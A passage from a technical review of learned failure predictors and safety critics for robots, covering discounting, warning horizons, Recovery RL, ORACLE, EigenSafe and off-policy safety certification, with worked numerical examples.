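Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if s is a failure and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value is 1 at a failure, which ends the episode, and at any other step it is γ times the average value one step later.

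Suppose a robot is sliding on ice and is certain to hit a wall in three steps.

| Steps before the collision | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value with γ = 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Value with γ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The collision is certain in all four columns, yet with γ = 0.9 the value three steps before it is 0.729. This is because the value of a state that is not itself a failure equals γ times the chance of failing after one step, plus γ² times the chance of failing after two, and so on. With γ = 1, these chances add up to the probability of ever failing, since an episode ends at its first failure. With a smaller γ, the value depends on both how likely a failure is and how soon it would come. With γ = 0.9, for example, an 81% chance of crashing at the next step gives the same value as a certain crash three steps away.

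Treating a discounted failure value as a probability can be dangerous. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a collision that is certain to happen in 22 steps has a value just below 0.1. An engineer who sets a limit of 0.1, thinking it means a 10% risk, would let the robot continue towards the collision.

Discounting remains common because it makes training more stable. Thananjeyan and colleagues train the critic on recorded transitions by minimising the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. The true value of the next step is unknown, so a separate copy of the network estimates it. For a robot parked forever in a safe state, the equation with γ = 1 becomes Q = Q, which any number satisfies. With γ = 0.9, it becomes Q = 0.9Q, and the only solution is Q = 0.

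The training that passes risk estimates back from a failure to earlier steps also passes back any errors in them. If the critic underestimates the risk at the last step before a collision, its estimates for every earlier step will also be too low.

A critic's estimate of the risk of an action depends on the policy that chooses the actions after it. Suppose a robot is four metres from a wall, moving at two metres per second, and continues forward for one more step. The risk is close to zero if the policy then brakes, but a collision is certain if it holds its speed, so the correct value for the same state and action differs between policies. Thananjeyan and colleagues train their critic on the combined behaviour of the task policy and the recovery policy that takes over when risk is high, because the task policy never acts alone. If engineers later removed the recovery policy, the critic would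 underestimate the risk.

When a planner applies a critic to the first action of a candidate plan, the critic estimates the risk of taking that action and then following the policy, which may behave quite differently from the rest of the plan. The policy can also change during training. Srinivasan and colleagues use the critic to limit the task policy's risk while that policy is still learning, so the critic has to be updated as the policy changes.

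### How far ahead a warning has to come

A vehicle moving at 5 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 5² / (2 × 5) = 2.5 metres to stop. If a predictor detects a collision only one 0.1-second step ahead, its warning comes 0.5 metres before impact. Full braking over that distance reduces the speed to only about 4.5 m/s, so the vehicle hits the obstacle with 80% of its original kinetic energy.

At 5 m/s, the warning has to come at least five steps ahead. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the vehicle travels another metre before it starts to slow, so it needs seven steps of warning. At 10 m/s, it needs ten metres to stop and ten steps of warning, even if the brakes respond at once, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

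A one-step classifier can provide this warning if the world model predicts far enough ahead. Ten predicted steps cover five metres in the first example. A sequence predictor needs a long enough built-in horizon. With a critic, the warning distance depends on γ and the alarm threshold. For a policy that never brakes and γ = 0.9, the critic's value is 0.59 five steps before the collision and 0.66 four steps before it. A threshold of 0.6 therefore triggers the alarm two metres from the obstacle, half a metre too late.

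The amount of warning needed also depends on what the machine can still do. A humanoid robot that can no longer prevent a fall can still protect its head and hands. In *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a small recurrent network uses the robot's tilt, rotation, joint angles and joint speeds to classify its state as safe or falling in under half a millisecond. When the network detects a fall, a protective policy takes over. In tests on a full-size humanoid, the system reduced peak contact forces by 68.3% compared with unprotected falls.

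Meng and colleagues trained the predictor on 65,536 simulated falls and kept another 16,384 for validation. They caused the falls with pushes, slips, obstacles, delayed commands, faulty sensor readings and changes to the robot's physical properties, often in combination. They labelled the first two-thirds of each recording as safe and the last 100 milliseconds before impact as falling, and excluded the rest from the loss. The safe part includes stumbles from which the robot recovered, because a false alarm would trigger a protective fall in a robot that was walking normally. Meng and colleagues report a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

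### A critic with a moving horizon

Ju and colleagues wanted warnings early enough to prevent the fall. At each step, their receding-horizon critic estimates the chance that the robot will get through the next H steps without failing. The critic learns from labels taken directly from recordings, unlike the critic in the equation above, which learns from its own estimates. Its predictions still depend on the policy that produced the recordings.

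The main part of the loss is cross-entropy, in which a failure n steps ahead counts 0.95ⁿ as much as an immediate one, or 28% at 25 steps, because much can still happen in between. Another part penalises sudden drops in predicted safety during safe stretches. Ju and colleagues train five such networks and combine their estimates using a measure that emphasises the most pessimistic ones.

The critic outputs a probability, but it is not calibrated. Only 20% of each training batch comes from safe stretches, so that the networks keep training on failures after these have become rare. This makes failure look far more common than it is, which raises the critic's estimates, while the lower weight on distant failures reduces them.

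Ju and colleagues compared the critic with their own version of the *SafeFall* predictor on the simulated four-legged robot. They counted errors over the last five steps of each episode.

| Measure | Critic, flat ground | *SafeFall* version, flat ground | Critic, uneven ground | *SafeFall* version, uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures missed | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
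| Average warning before failure | 0.60 s | 0.24 s | 0.50 s | 0.34 s |

The critic gave earlier warnings and missed fewer failures, but it raised four to five times as many false alarms. That trade-off suits a system that makes small corrections to the robot's actions, where an unnecessary correction does little harm. It would be much less suitable for a humanoid that drops to the floor at every alarm. When Ju and colleagues used each predictor to correct actions during training, the two sets of robots coped about equally well with noisy actions, but those trained with the critic coped better with pushes.

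Both predictors have a reported accuracy of about 62% on flat ground, which does not fit the error rates in the table. A critic that misses 8% of failures and raises false alarms in 7.4% of safe episodes should be right more than 90% of the time. The horizon is also unclear, because the text recommends 25 steps, or half a second, while the list of settings gives five. Even with a 25-step horizon, an average warning of 30 steps on flat ground means many alarms began at moments the training labels would have marked as safe.

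In the experiment with different horizons, longer horizons helped against strong pushes up to a point, but performance tended to get worse at 50 steps, or one second, especially on uneven ground. Whether a robot falls a second from now depends partly on future pushes and footholds, so the labels become noisier. The critic then becomes too cautious and interferes more often, which can itself make the robot fail.

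### Survival over the long run

If a machine runs indefinitely with even a small chance of failing at every step, it will eventually fail. Without a discount, the probability of ever failing is therefore 1 for every state and action, so it can't be used to rank them. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by estimating how quickly the chance of survival declines.

After enough steps, the chance that the machine has not yet failed shrinks by the same factor at every step, wherever it started:

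P(no failure in t steps, starting from s) ≈ k · φ(s) · gᵗ

The factor g, between 0 and 1, describes the policy as a whole. When g = 0.99, 37% of the runs that have survived so far will survive another 100 steps, compared with 90% when g = 0.999. The function φ describes the starting state, and k is a constant. If φ is twice as high for a firm grip on a bowl as for a loose one, a sufficiently long run is twice as likely to succeed when it starts with the firm grip. g and φ are the dominant eigenvalue and eigenfunction of the operator that moves survival probabilities forward by one step.

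A second function, ψ(s, a), extends φ to actions. Jang and colleagues train it together with g so that the score after a step equals, on average, g times the score before it, and the score after a failure is zero. A score of zero everywhere would also satisfy these conditions, so another part of the loss keeps the highest score near 1. The equation resembles the critic's, but training determines g from the data, whereas engineers choose γ.

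For a test on a real robot arm, Jang and colleagues recorded 150 successful attempts to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan, and 203 that ended in a spill or a collision. They trained one model to imitate the recorded actions and another to score them. At every step the arm generated 50 possible actions and carried out one. Over 20 trials per setting, choosing actions with higher scores led to more successes and fewer spills, and the best setting beat a model that imitated only the successful attempts. In one run where scores were not used to choose actions, the score dropped when the arm took a poor grip on the bowl, well before any almonds fell.

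The best setting used the action with the tenth-highest score. Always using the highest-scoring action worked less well, which Jang and colleagues attribute to unusual actions about which the record contains little information.

The formula describes the long run, so it guarantees little about the next few steps, which matter most to a vehicle about to brake. It also assumes that the machine can get from any safe state to any other without failing first. This is reasonable for a robot that patrols a building, but not for one that moves almonds from a bowl to a pan and does not return them. Like other critics, the score depends on the policy that collected the data, and a shortage of recorded failures can make an unfamiliar state look safe.

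### Predicting clearance instead of collision

To get each collision label, a machine must carry out an action and record the result. A robot that drove left around a box has no record of what would have happened if it had gone right. *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by predicting the smallest distance to any obstacle along a plan. During data collection, the robot carries a lidar as well as a camera. A program can then calculate how close any plan would have brought the robot to the lidar points, even if the robot never drove that plan.

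Sharma and colleagues labelled the recorded route and 50 generated alternatives for each of 278,518 recorded scenes, about 14 million plans in total. Many of these plans would have ended in a collision, but the robot did not have to hit anything to produce the labels.

When running, the model uses only the camera. It estimates depth in the current image and the 20 before it, which cover two seconds, and combines the result with a planned sequence of 50 speed and steering commands, which covers five seconds. It then predicts the smallest clearance as a mean and a spread. In one example, a plan passed 11.5 centimetres from an obstacle that had just left the camera's view. MonoMPC, an earlier system that uses only the latest image, rated the plan as safe, but the new model rated it as dangerous.

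The risk depends on both the mean and the spread of the predicted clearance. Suppose the minimum acceptable clearance is 0.35 metres, the value in these experiments, and the model predicts a mean of 0.60 metres. If the standard deviation is 0.15 metres, the chance of falling below the minimum is about 5%. If it is 0.30 metres, the chance is about 20%. Sharma and colleagues use a related statistic instead of this probability, but it also grows with the spread. The first part of their loss rewards distributions that fit the measured clearances. The second part penalises risk estimates that are too high for safe plans or too low for unsafe ones, because a model that fits well can still overestimate the spread enough to rule out a safe plan.

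A minimum clearance does not account for speed. A plan can end at full speed just above the threshold, leaving no room to brake in the next planning cycle. Sharma and colleagues therefore also limit how much of its spare clearance the robot may use. With a threshold of 0.35 metres and the nearest obstacle 2.35 metres away, the robot has two metres to spare. If it may use half of that, every plan must stay at least 1.35 metres from any obstacle. They set the limit at 95%, which lowers the required clearance to 0.45 metres, only slightly above the threshold.

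On a wheeled robot driving among cardboard boxes, the complete system collided in 7%, 3% and 0% of runs on three courses, with 30 runs on each. MonoMPC collided in 37%, 23% and 70%, while driving at less than half the speed. In a separate corridor test, the complete system collided in 4% of runs, while FlowNav, which imitates human driving without estimating risk, collided in 50%. These results do not establish that clearance is a better prediction target than collision, because MonoMPC also predicts clearance, FlowNav predicts neither, and the complete system also has a different planner.

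Clearance labels are proximity labels, so they have the faults described earlier. Labels for plans that the robot never drove also depend on the assumption that everything else would have stayed where it was. That assumption holds for cardboard boxes, but a pedestrian might have moved out of the robot's path or into it.

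## Using the predicted risk to choose, reject or replace actions

A risk score affects a machine's behaviour only through a rule for acting on the score. Some rules rank whole plans, and others check a single action that a policy has proposed, just before the machine carries it out.

| Use of the score | Rule | If every option is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty | Add λ times the risk to each plan's cost and take the cheapest plan | The machine takes the cheapest plan anyway |
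| Dominant collision cost | Make a certain collision cost more than any other fault | The machine takes the cheapest plan anyway |
| Relative cut-off | Discard plans whose risk exceeds the lowest by more than a set amount, then take the one that best serves the task | The least dangerous plans remain, however dangerous they are |
| Small correction | Replace the proposed action with a safer one close to it | The machine carries out the proposed action or hands over control |
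| Handover | If the risk of the proposed action exceeds a limit, let a recovery policy act instead | The recovery policy acts, whether or not it can help |

### Weighing risk against progress

A weighted penalty is easy to add to a planner, but its weight λ is hard to choose. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned a method that subtracts λ times a safety critic's risk estimate from the task reward. The best λ was 10 in one simulated task and 5,000 in another, partly because the tasks measured progress on different scales. Another method in their comparison, Lagrangian relaxation, raises λ during training while the estimated risk is above a limit and lowers it while the risk is below. The starting value of λ still strongly affected the results.

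The planner in *BADGR* tries to avoid this problem by making a predicted collision outweigh everything else. The cost of each step in a plan is

c + α₁ · [(1 − c) · x + c] + α₂ · [(1 − c) · b + c]

where c is the predicted collision probability, x is how far the robot is off the goal direction as a fraction of 180°, b is the predicted chance of bumpy ground, and the user sets the weights α₁ and α₂. If c is 1, both brackets take their highest value, 1, so a colliding step earns no credit for heading towards the goal or staying on smooth ground. It costs 1 + α₁ + α₂, while a step without a collision costs at most α₁ + α₂.

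The collision cost dominates less clearly when the predictor is unsure. Suppose α₁ is 1 and the user has set α₂ to 0 because bumpy ground does not matter for the job. A step straight towards the goal with a 10% collision risk has a cost of 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, and a risk-free step 45° off course has a cost of 0.25. The planner therefore accepts the 10% risk to avoid the detour. Summing costs over several steps can weaken the influence of the collision cost further. A ten-step plan that heads straight for the goal and collides only at the last step has a total cost of 2, while ten safe steps at 45° total 2.5. A crash would add more to the total if the predictor also marked every step after the impact as a collision.

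### Discarding the riskiest plans

In *Motion Primitives-based Navigation Planning using Deep Collision Prediction*, Nguyen, Fyhn and colleagues (2022) object to combining progress and risk in one reward because a large enough gain in progress can outweigh a collision. Their planner, ORACLE, assesses risk first and the goal second. It flies a 1.2-kilogram drone that has a depth camera but no map and no estimate of its own position.

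ORACLE chooses among 64 fixed manoeuvres, each holding one speed and one steering angle for 18 steps. A network predicts the collision probability at every step of each manoeuvre, and the planner adds up the probabilities, giving earlier steps more weight. The planner then discards every manoeuvre whose total exceeds the lowest total by more than a set threshold, and picks the remaining manoeuvre closest to the goal direction.

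In the example of the delivery robot and the trolley, the three plans had collision risks of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02, so a threshold of 0.10 sets the cut-off at 0.12. This rules out plan A, the tight squeeze past the trolley, however much progress it would make. The robot chooses plan B, slowing down and keeping to the wall, because this leaves it closer to the goal than plan C, going round. The threshold is easier to interpret than λ because it is the most extra risk the robot may take for the sake of progress.

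However, the cut-off moves with the lowest risk. If the corridor fills with people and every risk rises by 0.40, the cut-off rises to 0.52 and the robot still chooses plan B, which now has a 50% chance of ending in a collision. A fixed limit of 0.20 would reject all three plans, so engineers who use a fixed limit have to decide what the machine does when no plan passes. Braking makes sense for a slow delivery robot but not for a drone, which has to stay in the air.

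Nguyen and colleagues trained the network entirely in simulation, on about 1.5 million examples, then flew the drone through a corridor full of unfamiliar obstacles and along 110 metres of a narrow underground mine. These flights show that the rule works on a real drone, but they did not include a comparison with a weighted penalty.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

A company may buy a robot whose policy it cannot retrain. Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, a master's thesis, put a separate safety check between such a policy and the robot. Their critic estimates both the risk of a collision and a broader cost for approaching obstacles. For each proposed action, the check follows these rules:

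1. If the action does not move the robot towards the nearest obstacle, execute it unchanged.
2. If the obstacle is very close and the collision risk is high, let a recovery network add an escape movement to the action.
3. If the risk is moderate, search for safer actions within a small distance of the proposed one.
4. Execute the best of these only if it lowers the collision risk by a set margin. Otherwise, execute the original action.

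Chen and Nan tested the check on a simulated robot arm that had to carry an object over a wall. Without the check, the arm avoided collisions in 9 of 150 episodes. It avoided them in 108 episodes with the recovery network alone, and in 130 with small corrections as well. The corrections reduced recovery steps per episode from 12.6 to 10.8 because they kept the arm out of some situations that would have needed recovery. The arm completed the task in 95.3% of episodes with the check, compared with 90.0% without it, because it no longer got stuck against the wall.

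The simulator gave the check exact distances to the obstacles, which a robot with a camera would have to estimate. The results also come from a single trained model. In another test, with a simulated arm reaching past an obstacle, the share of episodes with a collision fell from 70% to zero. The figures for that test are inconsistent, because Chen and Nan count a clearance of 20 millimetres or less as a collision but report an average minimum clearance of 13.2 millimetres with the check active.

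### Recovery RL: handing over control

Thananjeyan and colleagues designed Recovery RL for robots that are still learning a task and will try dangerous actions along the way. It uses two policies. The task policy learns only to complete the task, and the recovery policy learns only to lower the safety critic's estimate. At every step, the task policy proposes an action a in the current state s, and the algorithm applies one rule:

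- If Q(s, a) ≤ ε, the robot executes a.
- If Q(s, a) > ε, the robot executes an action from the recovery policy instead.

Here Q is the critic's estimate of discounted future failure, and ε is a limit that Thananjeyan and colleagues set between 0.05 and 0.35. They first train the critic and the recovery policy on staged failures. The robot then practises the task while the critic, the recovery policy and the task policy continue to learn.

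The recovery policy has two versions. The model-free version is a network trained to output the action with the lowest critic estimate. The model-based version uses a world model to predict several steps ahead and looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total estimate.

The handover can prevent the task policy from learning from its mistakes. Suppose the task policy proposes driving into a wall, and the recovery policy backs the robot away. If the training data record only the executed action, the task policy never learns what follows from its own proposal and may keep proposing the wall. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore relabel the action in the task policy's data, storing the proposed action with what happened next. In the relabelled data, driving at the wall moves the robot backwards, which makes no progress, so the task policy learns to try something else. Without relabelling,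 the robot rarely completed the task.

The critic's data keep the actions that the robot executed. If engineers relabelled these actions too, the critic would learn that driving at a wall is harmless.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL in six simulated domains:

- **Navigation 1 and Navigation 2:** a point moves across a plane to a goal without hitting obstacles.
- **Maze:** a point finds its way through corridors without touching the walls.
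- **Image Maze:** a shorter maze in which the agent sees only camera images.
- **Object Extraction:** a gripper lifts a red block from among others without toppling any.
- **Object Extraction with a moving obstacle:** the same task while another arm swings in and out of the workspace.

The Recovery RL paper compared its method with five earlier ones that train a single policy for both task and safety. Four of these used the same pretrained critic, so the comparison mostly tests how a robot should use a risk estimate, not how well it can learn one. The paper measured successes per violation, where a violation is any failure that the safety rule forbids. In each domain, Recovery RL scored between two and 20 times as high as the next best method. In the task with blocks, only the version with a model-based recovery policy did clearly better than the earlier methods.

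The physical test used a da Vinci surgical robot, whose cables make its movements imprecise. Guided by overhead images of 48 by 64 pixels, the robot had to bring the tip of its instrument within two millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method. This test compared it only with Lagrangian relaxation and a policy that had no safety measures, using three training runs of each.

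### What successes per violation can hide

To avoid dividing by zero, Thananjeyan and colleagues add one to both counts:

ratio = (successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

The ratio is the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of violations plus one. It is 10 both for a robot with 99 successes and nine violations and for one with nine successes and no violations, though a warehouse operator might prefer the first and a surgeon would prefer the second. A robot that never moves has a ratio of 1, twice that of a robot with 49 successes and 99 violations. When violations are rare, a few of them change the ratio greatly. With 100 successes, going from four violations to none raises it from about 20 to 101.

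The separate counts of task completions and safety violations support Recovery RL better than their ratio does. In most domains the earlier methods completed the task about as often but violated the safety rule far more, so most of the gain came from fewer violations. The exception was the block task with a moving obstacle, where Recovery RL was safer than the next best method but completed the task less often. All the counts come from training, while the robot was still improving, so they do not measure the finished system's failure rate. Thananjeyan and colleagues also tuned every method to maximise the ratio, and an operator who cared more about safety would have chosen other settings.

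The ratio also doesn't distinguish between a critic that gives no warning and a recovery policy that cannot act on one. In the block task without the moving obstacle, the recovery policy was already in control in at least 95% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger, although possibly too late. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was inactive in every violation, so the critic had missed the danger. A better recovery policy would help in the block task, but it wouldn't help the surgical robot until the critic improved. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that when the critic gives a timely warning, the robot could call a human instead of using the recovery policy.

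### Forecasting failure on a real robot arm

A recovery policy does not have to be learned. In *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm places a wrench on a nut with one to two millimetres to spare. The nut can turn when the wrench touches it, and the wrench can jam. At each step, a small network uses the recent positions of the wrench and nut to estimate the chance that the attempt will succeed before time runs out. If that chance drops below a limit, the arm lifts the wrench and tries again.

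Liu and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 simulated attempts with the largest nut. They then ran 50 trials on the real arm for each method with each of three nut sizes. Two of the sizes were new to the network. They also tested a simpler rule that ignores the positions and retries when an attempt has lasted so long that success is unlikely.

| Method | Success, large nut | Success, medium nut | Success, small nut | Failures in 150 trials |
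|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 94% | 92% | 92% | 11 |
| Retry based on elapsed time | 100% | 96% | 94% | 5 |
| Retry based on learned forecast | 100% | 100% | 96% | 2 |

Retrying based on elapsed time alone prevented six of the 11 failures. Retrying based on the learned forecast prevented three more, too few to show that it is more reliable than the timer. The forecast had a clearer advantage in speed, with successful trials taking fewer steps for every nut size. With the forecast, the arm retried in 2% to 14% of successful trials, depending on the nut, compared with 13% to 27% with the timer.

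A small gain per attempt matters when the arm has to repeat the movement. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the expected number of successes before the first failure is p / (1 − p). For the smallest nut, that is 11.5 at a success rate of 92% and 24 at 96%. These estimates are based on four and two failures, respectively, but in runs of up to 20 repetitions, the arm also kept going longer with the forecast than without retries. The method suits this task because lifting a wrench is nearly always safe and an unnecessary retry takes only a few seconds, whereas a car at a junction has no equivalent way to back out and try again.

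### Why the chosen plan is riskier than its score

Choosing the plan with the lowest score favours plans whose risk the predictor has underestimated. Suppose a planner compares 50 plans that all have a true collision risk of 0.10. The predictor is right on average, but its score for each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The lowest of 50 such errors averages about 2.25 standard deviations below zero, so the lowest score averages

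0.10 − 2.25 × 0.03 ≈ 0.03

The planner expects a 3% risk and takes a 10% one. Comparing more plans makes the problem worse.

| Plans compared | Average lowest score | Chance that at least one scores below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.065 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.054 | 39% |
| 50 | 0.033 | 91% |
| 500 | 0.009 | over 99% |

A limit of 0.05 would reject any one of these plans, each with a true risk of 0.10, 95% of the time. With 50 such plans, at least one usually gets through. Even if the planner also had a plan with a true risk of 0.05, and the predictor scored it exactly, the planner would choose one of the more dangerous plans 91% of the time. Testing the predictor on randomly chosen plans would not reveal this problem, because its average error over all plans is zero.

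Real errors are not independent, because two plans that differ by a few centimetres will usually have similar errors. This makes 50 similar plans behave more like a handful of different ones. But errors also tend to be larger for unusual plans, which the predictor has had little training on, and if it underestimates the risk of even one plan badly enough, the planner will choose that plan. Some planners also search in several rounds, generating new plans close to the best ones so far. Each round can then take them further into areas where the scores are too low.

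The model-based recovery policy of Thananjeyan and colleagues searches in this way, with 400 samples in each of five rounds. Even so, it handled the blocks better than the model-free version. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that it compensates better for the critic's errors. This may be because it adds up estimates over several predicted states, so an error in one estimate has less influence.

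### Pessimism, fewer candidates and retraining

One remedy is to bias the predictor toward overestimating risk. Thananjeyan and colleagues train two critics and use the higher estimate. In the example with 50 plans, using the higher of two independent scores would raise the lowest score, on average, from 0.03 to about 0.06. Critics trained on the same data share many of their errors, so the real benefit would be smaller.

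ORACLE calculates its pessimistic score as

mean + α · standard deviation

where a larger α means more caution. To find the spread, the planner runs the network several times with random parts switched off and with slightly different values for the drone's speed and rotation. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in a simulator with unfamiliar obstacles and a speed estimate that was wrong by one metre per second, although the drone's target speed was only 1.25. Without the pessimistic score, it crashed in all 20 flights, after 25.9 seconds on average. With it, the drone crashed in ten of 20 and flew for 62.9 seconds on average. Under easy conditions, neither version crashed.

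This score changes the planner's choice only if some plans are more uncertain than others. If every plan has the same standard deviation, adding a multiple of it raises all scores equally. The added term can still help when scores are compared with a fixed limit, because the chosen plan's score is then closer to its true risk.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues, in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), train a single critic to give cautious estimates of the failure probability and restrict the policy to actions that the critic considers safe enough. They prove that, with high probability, the chance of failure stays below a bound throughout training, though such a bound still allows some failures. Their robots sometimes failed even when the permitted risk was zero, which the researchers attribute mainly to the neural network's errors early in training. The proof cannot fully account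 for these errors. They add that the method needs further assumptions for inherently difficult tasks, such as those in which the robot struggles to stay stable.

Comparing fewer plans also reduces the selection error. In the example, going from 50 plans to five raises the average lowest score from 0.03 to 0.065. But five plans may not include a good one. One compromise is to compare only a restricted set of sensible plans. ORACLE uses 64 fixed manoeuvres that all stay within the camera's view, and Chen and Nan search only near the proposed action. Jang and colleagues' almond-pouring arm did better with the tenth-highest of 50 safety scores than with the highest, which is some evidence that taking the best score can be a mistake.

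Engineers can also retrain the predictor on the plans that the planner chose. If the planner keeps choosing a plan because the predictor underestimates its risk, carrying out the plan provides the data to correct that estimate. Gandhi and colleagues did this when they let their trained drone crash in a second round of flights. They did not measure how much that round contributed, and in Recovery RL, turning off updates during the task did little harm. This kind of retraining requires the machine to carry out plans that may fail, so it is much easier in a simulator than on a road.

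A safety check active during data collection keeps collisions out of the new data, as a human monitor's takeovers do. Chen and Nan warn that a critic retrained on such data may gradually learn to underestimate the danger. They keep adding earlier data, which include deliberate collisions, to the training batches. This preserves the critic's ability to recognize crashes, but it does not show what would have happened without each intervention.

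### When caution stops the machine

Pessimistic scores, a high λ and a low limit all reduce risk by ruling out more actions. Beyond some point, the remaining actions no longer lead to the goal. Suppose a robot has to pass through a doorway that the critic scores at 0.12, and the limit is 0.10. Each time the task policy selects an action that would take the robot through, the recovery policy backs it away instead, so the robot avoids collisions but never reaches its goal.

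Chen and Nan observed such a failure when they ran Recovery RL on the task of carrying an object over a wall.

| Safety method | Task success | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 94.0% |
| Recovery RL, limit 0.5 | 0% | 6.0% |
| Recovery RL, limit 0.8 | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| Chen and Nan's corrections and recovery | 95.3% | 13.3% |

With a limit of 0.5, the arm rarely collided but never completed the task, because the recovery actions replaced the movements that would have carried the object over the wall. Raising the limit to 0.8 restored the success rate, but the collisions returned. None of the other limits that Chen and Nan tried gave a higher success rate. The result shows that a low collision rate means little without the success rate. It does not show that Recovery RL must fail on this task, because Chen and Nan tried the other limits on a model trained with a limit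 of 0.5, without retraining it for each one, and were comparing a rival method with their own.

The right limit also depends on the critic's discount factor γ. Thananjeyan and colleagues used γ = 0.8 and a limit of 0.3 in Navigation 1, and γ = 0.55 and a limit of 0.05 on the surgical robot. For a collision that is certain to happen, both settings trigger a handover five steps ahead, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33 and 0.55⁵ is just over 0.05, even though the second limit is one-sixth of the first. Raising γ without raising the limit makes the recovery policy take over earlier. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if γ is too high, the critic gives similar estimates across large parts of the map and no longer separates safe places from dangerous ones.

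Hand-built rules can also stop a machine. The lidar-guided robot used for comparison in *BADGR* treated the tall grass around it as an obstacle, turned in a full circle without finding an acceptable path, and stopped.

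## Situations that the recorded failures do not cover

A planner that takes the predicted risk into account properly can still drive a robot into a hazard that the predictor has never encountered. Suppose a delivery robot has learned from collisions with walls, doors and trolleys and then comes to the top of a staircase. The predictor may report a low risk because the space ahead is empty, which nearly always meant safe driving in the recorded data. Training fits a network's output only for inputs similar to the recorded ones. For other inputs, the output depends on which recorded inputs the network treats as similar, and most of those are safe because failures are rare. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, warn that such a predictor may wrongly classify an unsafe environment as safe. Testing the predictor on held-out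 recordings will not reveal the problem if those recordings have no staircases either.

### New policies and old records

When a robot gets a new policy, the recorded failures cover fewer of the situations it will meet, because the record mostly shows what happened under the old policy. Suppose the old policy took a wide route around a loading bay on nine trips in ten and a narrow passage on the tenth. If the new policy always takes the narrow passage, only a tenth of the recorded trips are relevant to its risk.

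Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, calculate how much data such a change requires. They consider a log of single decisions, each with the situation, the action and the outcome, and count an outcome as a failure if it exceeds a set budget. To certify that a new policy keeps its failure rate below a limit, the log needs a number of decisions of the order of

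n = W · u · log(K/δ) / γ²

W is the largest ratio of how often the new policy would take an action to how often the old one took it, which is ten in the loading-bay example. The highest acceptable failure rate is u, and the new policy's true failure rate is γ below that. K is the number of candidate policies, and δ is the accepted chance of certifying an unsafe one. For a simple class of problems, Bourigault and Bourigault prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

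Suppose the robot may collide on at most 1% of trips, the new policy's true rate is 0.5%, and engineers compare ten policies with δ at 5%. The formula gives about 21,000 trips. In the simulations, a standard method needed about five times the formula's value to certify a safe policy 90% of the time, or about 106,000 trips here. If the old software had used the passage on only one trip in 100, about 1.06 million trips would be needed. In both cases, about 10,600 of the trips go through the passage and about 53 of those end in a collision, and adding more trips along the wide route would not help.

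A test on real data showed a similar pattern, although it concerned the cost of sending requests to five language models and did not involve robots. Certifying that at least 99% of requests stayed within budget required about 8,600 logged requests when W was 5 and about 50,300 when W was 25.

The guarantee weakens abruptly as coverage gets thinner. According to *Coverage Cliffs in Learning from Logged World Feedback*, if the log has too little relevant data near the limit, the certified loss must jump to a higher value or become meaningless. Suppose the loss is a robot's impact speed, which cannot exceed 2 m/s. With enough data, engineers might certify that 99% of trips stay below 0.3 m/s. With somewhat less data, they may be able to certify only the 2 m/s maximum they already knew. The new policy may still be better than the old one, so a failed certificate is not evidence of danger.

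The amount of data needed also depends on what engineers keep from the log. If their summary includes the action only for outcomes within the budget, they can't tell from it which action caused each failure. Bourigault and Bourigault show that, for a 1% limit, this can require on the order of 99 times as much data. In the simplest case, engineers can avoid this increase by also keeping a count of how often the machine took each action.

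These results cover single decisions, but a plan contains many. If the old policy would have chosen the planned action half the time at each of ten steps, it would have followed the whole plan only once in 1,024 attempts on average. A one-step classifier and a world model can combine steps from different episodes, so the record does not have to contain the whole plan, but the world model's errors then accumulate with each step.

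Safety interventions can also put a machine in unfamiliar situations. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) used a simulated robot arm, with a moving object in its workspace, to test policies that had learned from human demonstrations. Without a safety mechanism, the arm's success rate averaged 91% across three tasks. With a control barrier function, which alters commands to steer the arm away from the object, the average was 4%. With a system that only slowed or stopped the arm along its intended path, it was 69% to 72%. Römer and colleagues attribute the difference to the detours, which took the arm to positions that were not in the demonstrations. They also left speed out of the policies' inputs so that slowing down would not make those inputs unfamiliar.

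### Slowing down when the predictor is unsure

Kahn and colleagues also had their robots slow down, but in response to the collision predictor's uncertainty. They trained several networks, each on a random resample of the recorded data, a technique called bootstrapping. The networks' predictions tend to differ more where data are sparse. The researchers also ran each network several times with random parts switched off, as ORACLE does.

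Each network produces a raw score that can be any number, and a function S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns it into a probability. If m is the average raw score and s its standard deviation, the cautious collision estimate is

P = S(m + k · s)

where k sets how much the uncertainty counts. Kahn and colleagues measure the spread before converting the scores because probabilities near zero hide disagreement. Raw scores of −6 and −12 are far apart, but both give a probability below 0.3%.

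The planner then minimises

task cost + λ · P · speed²

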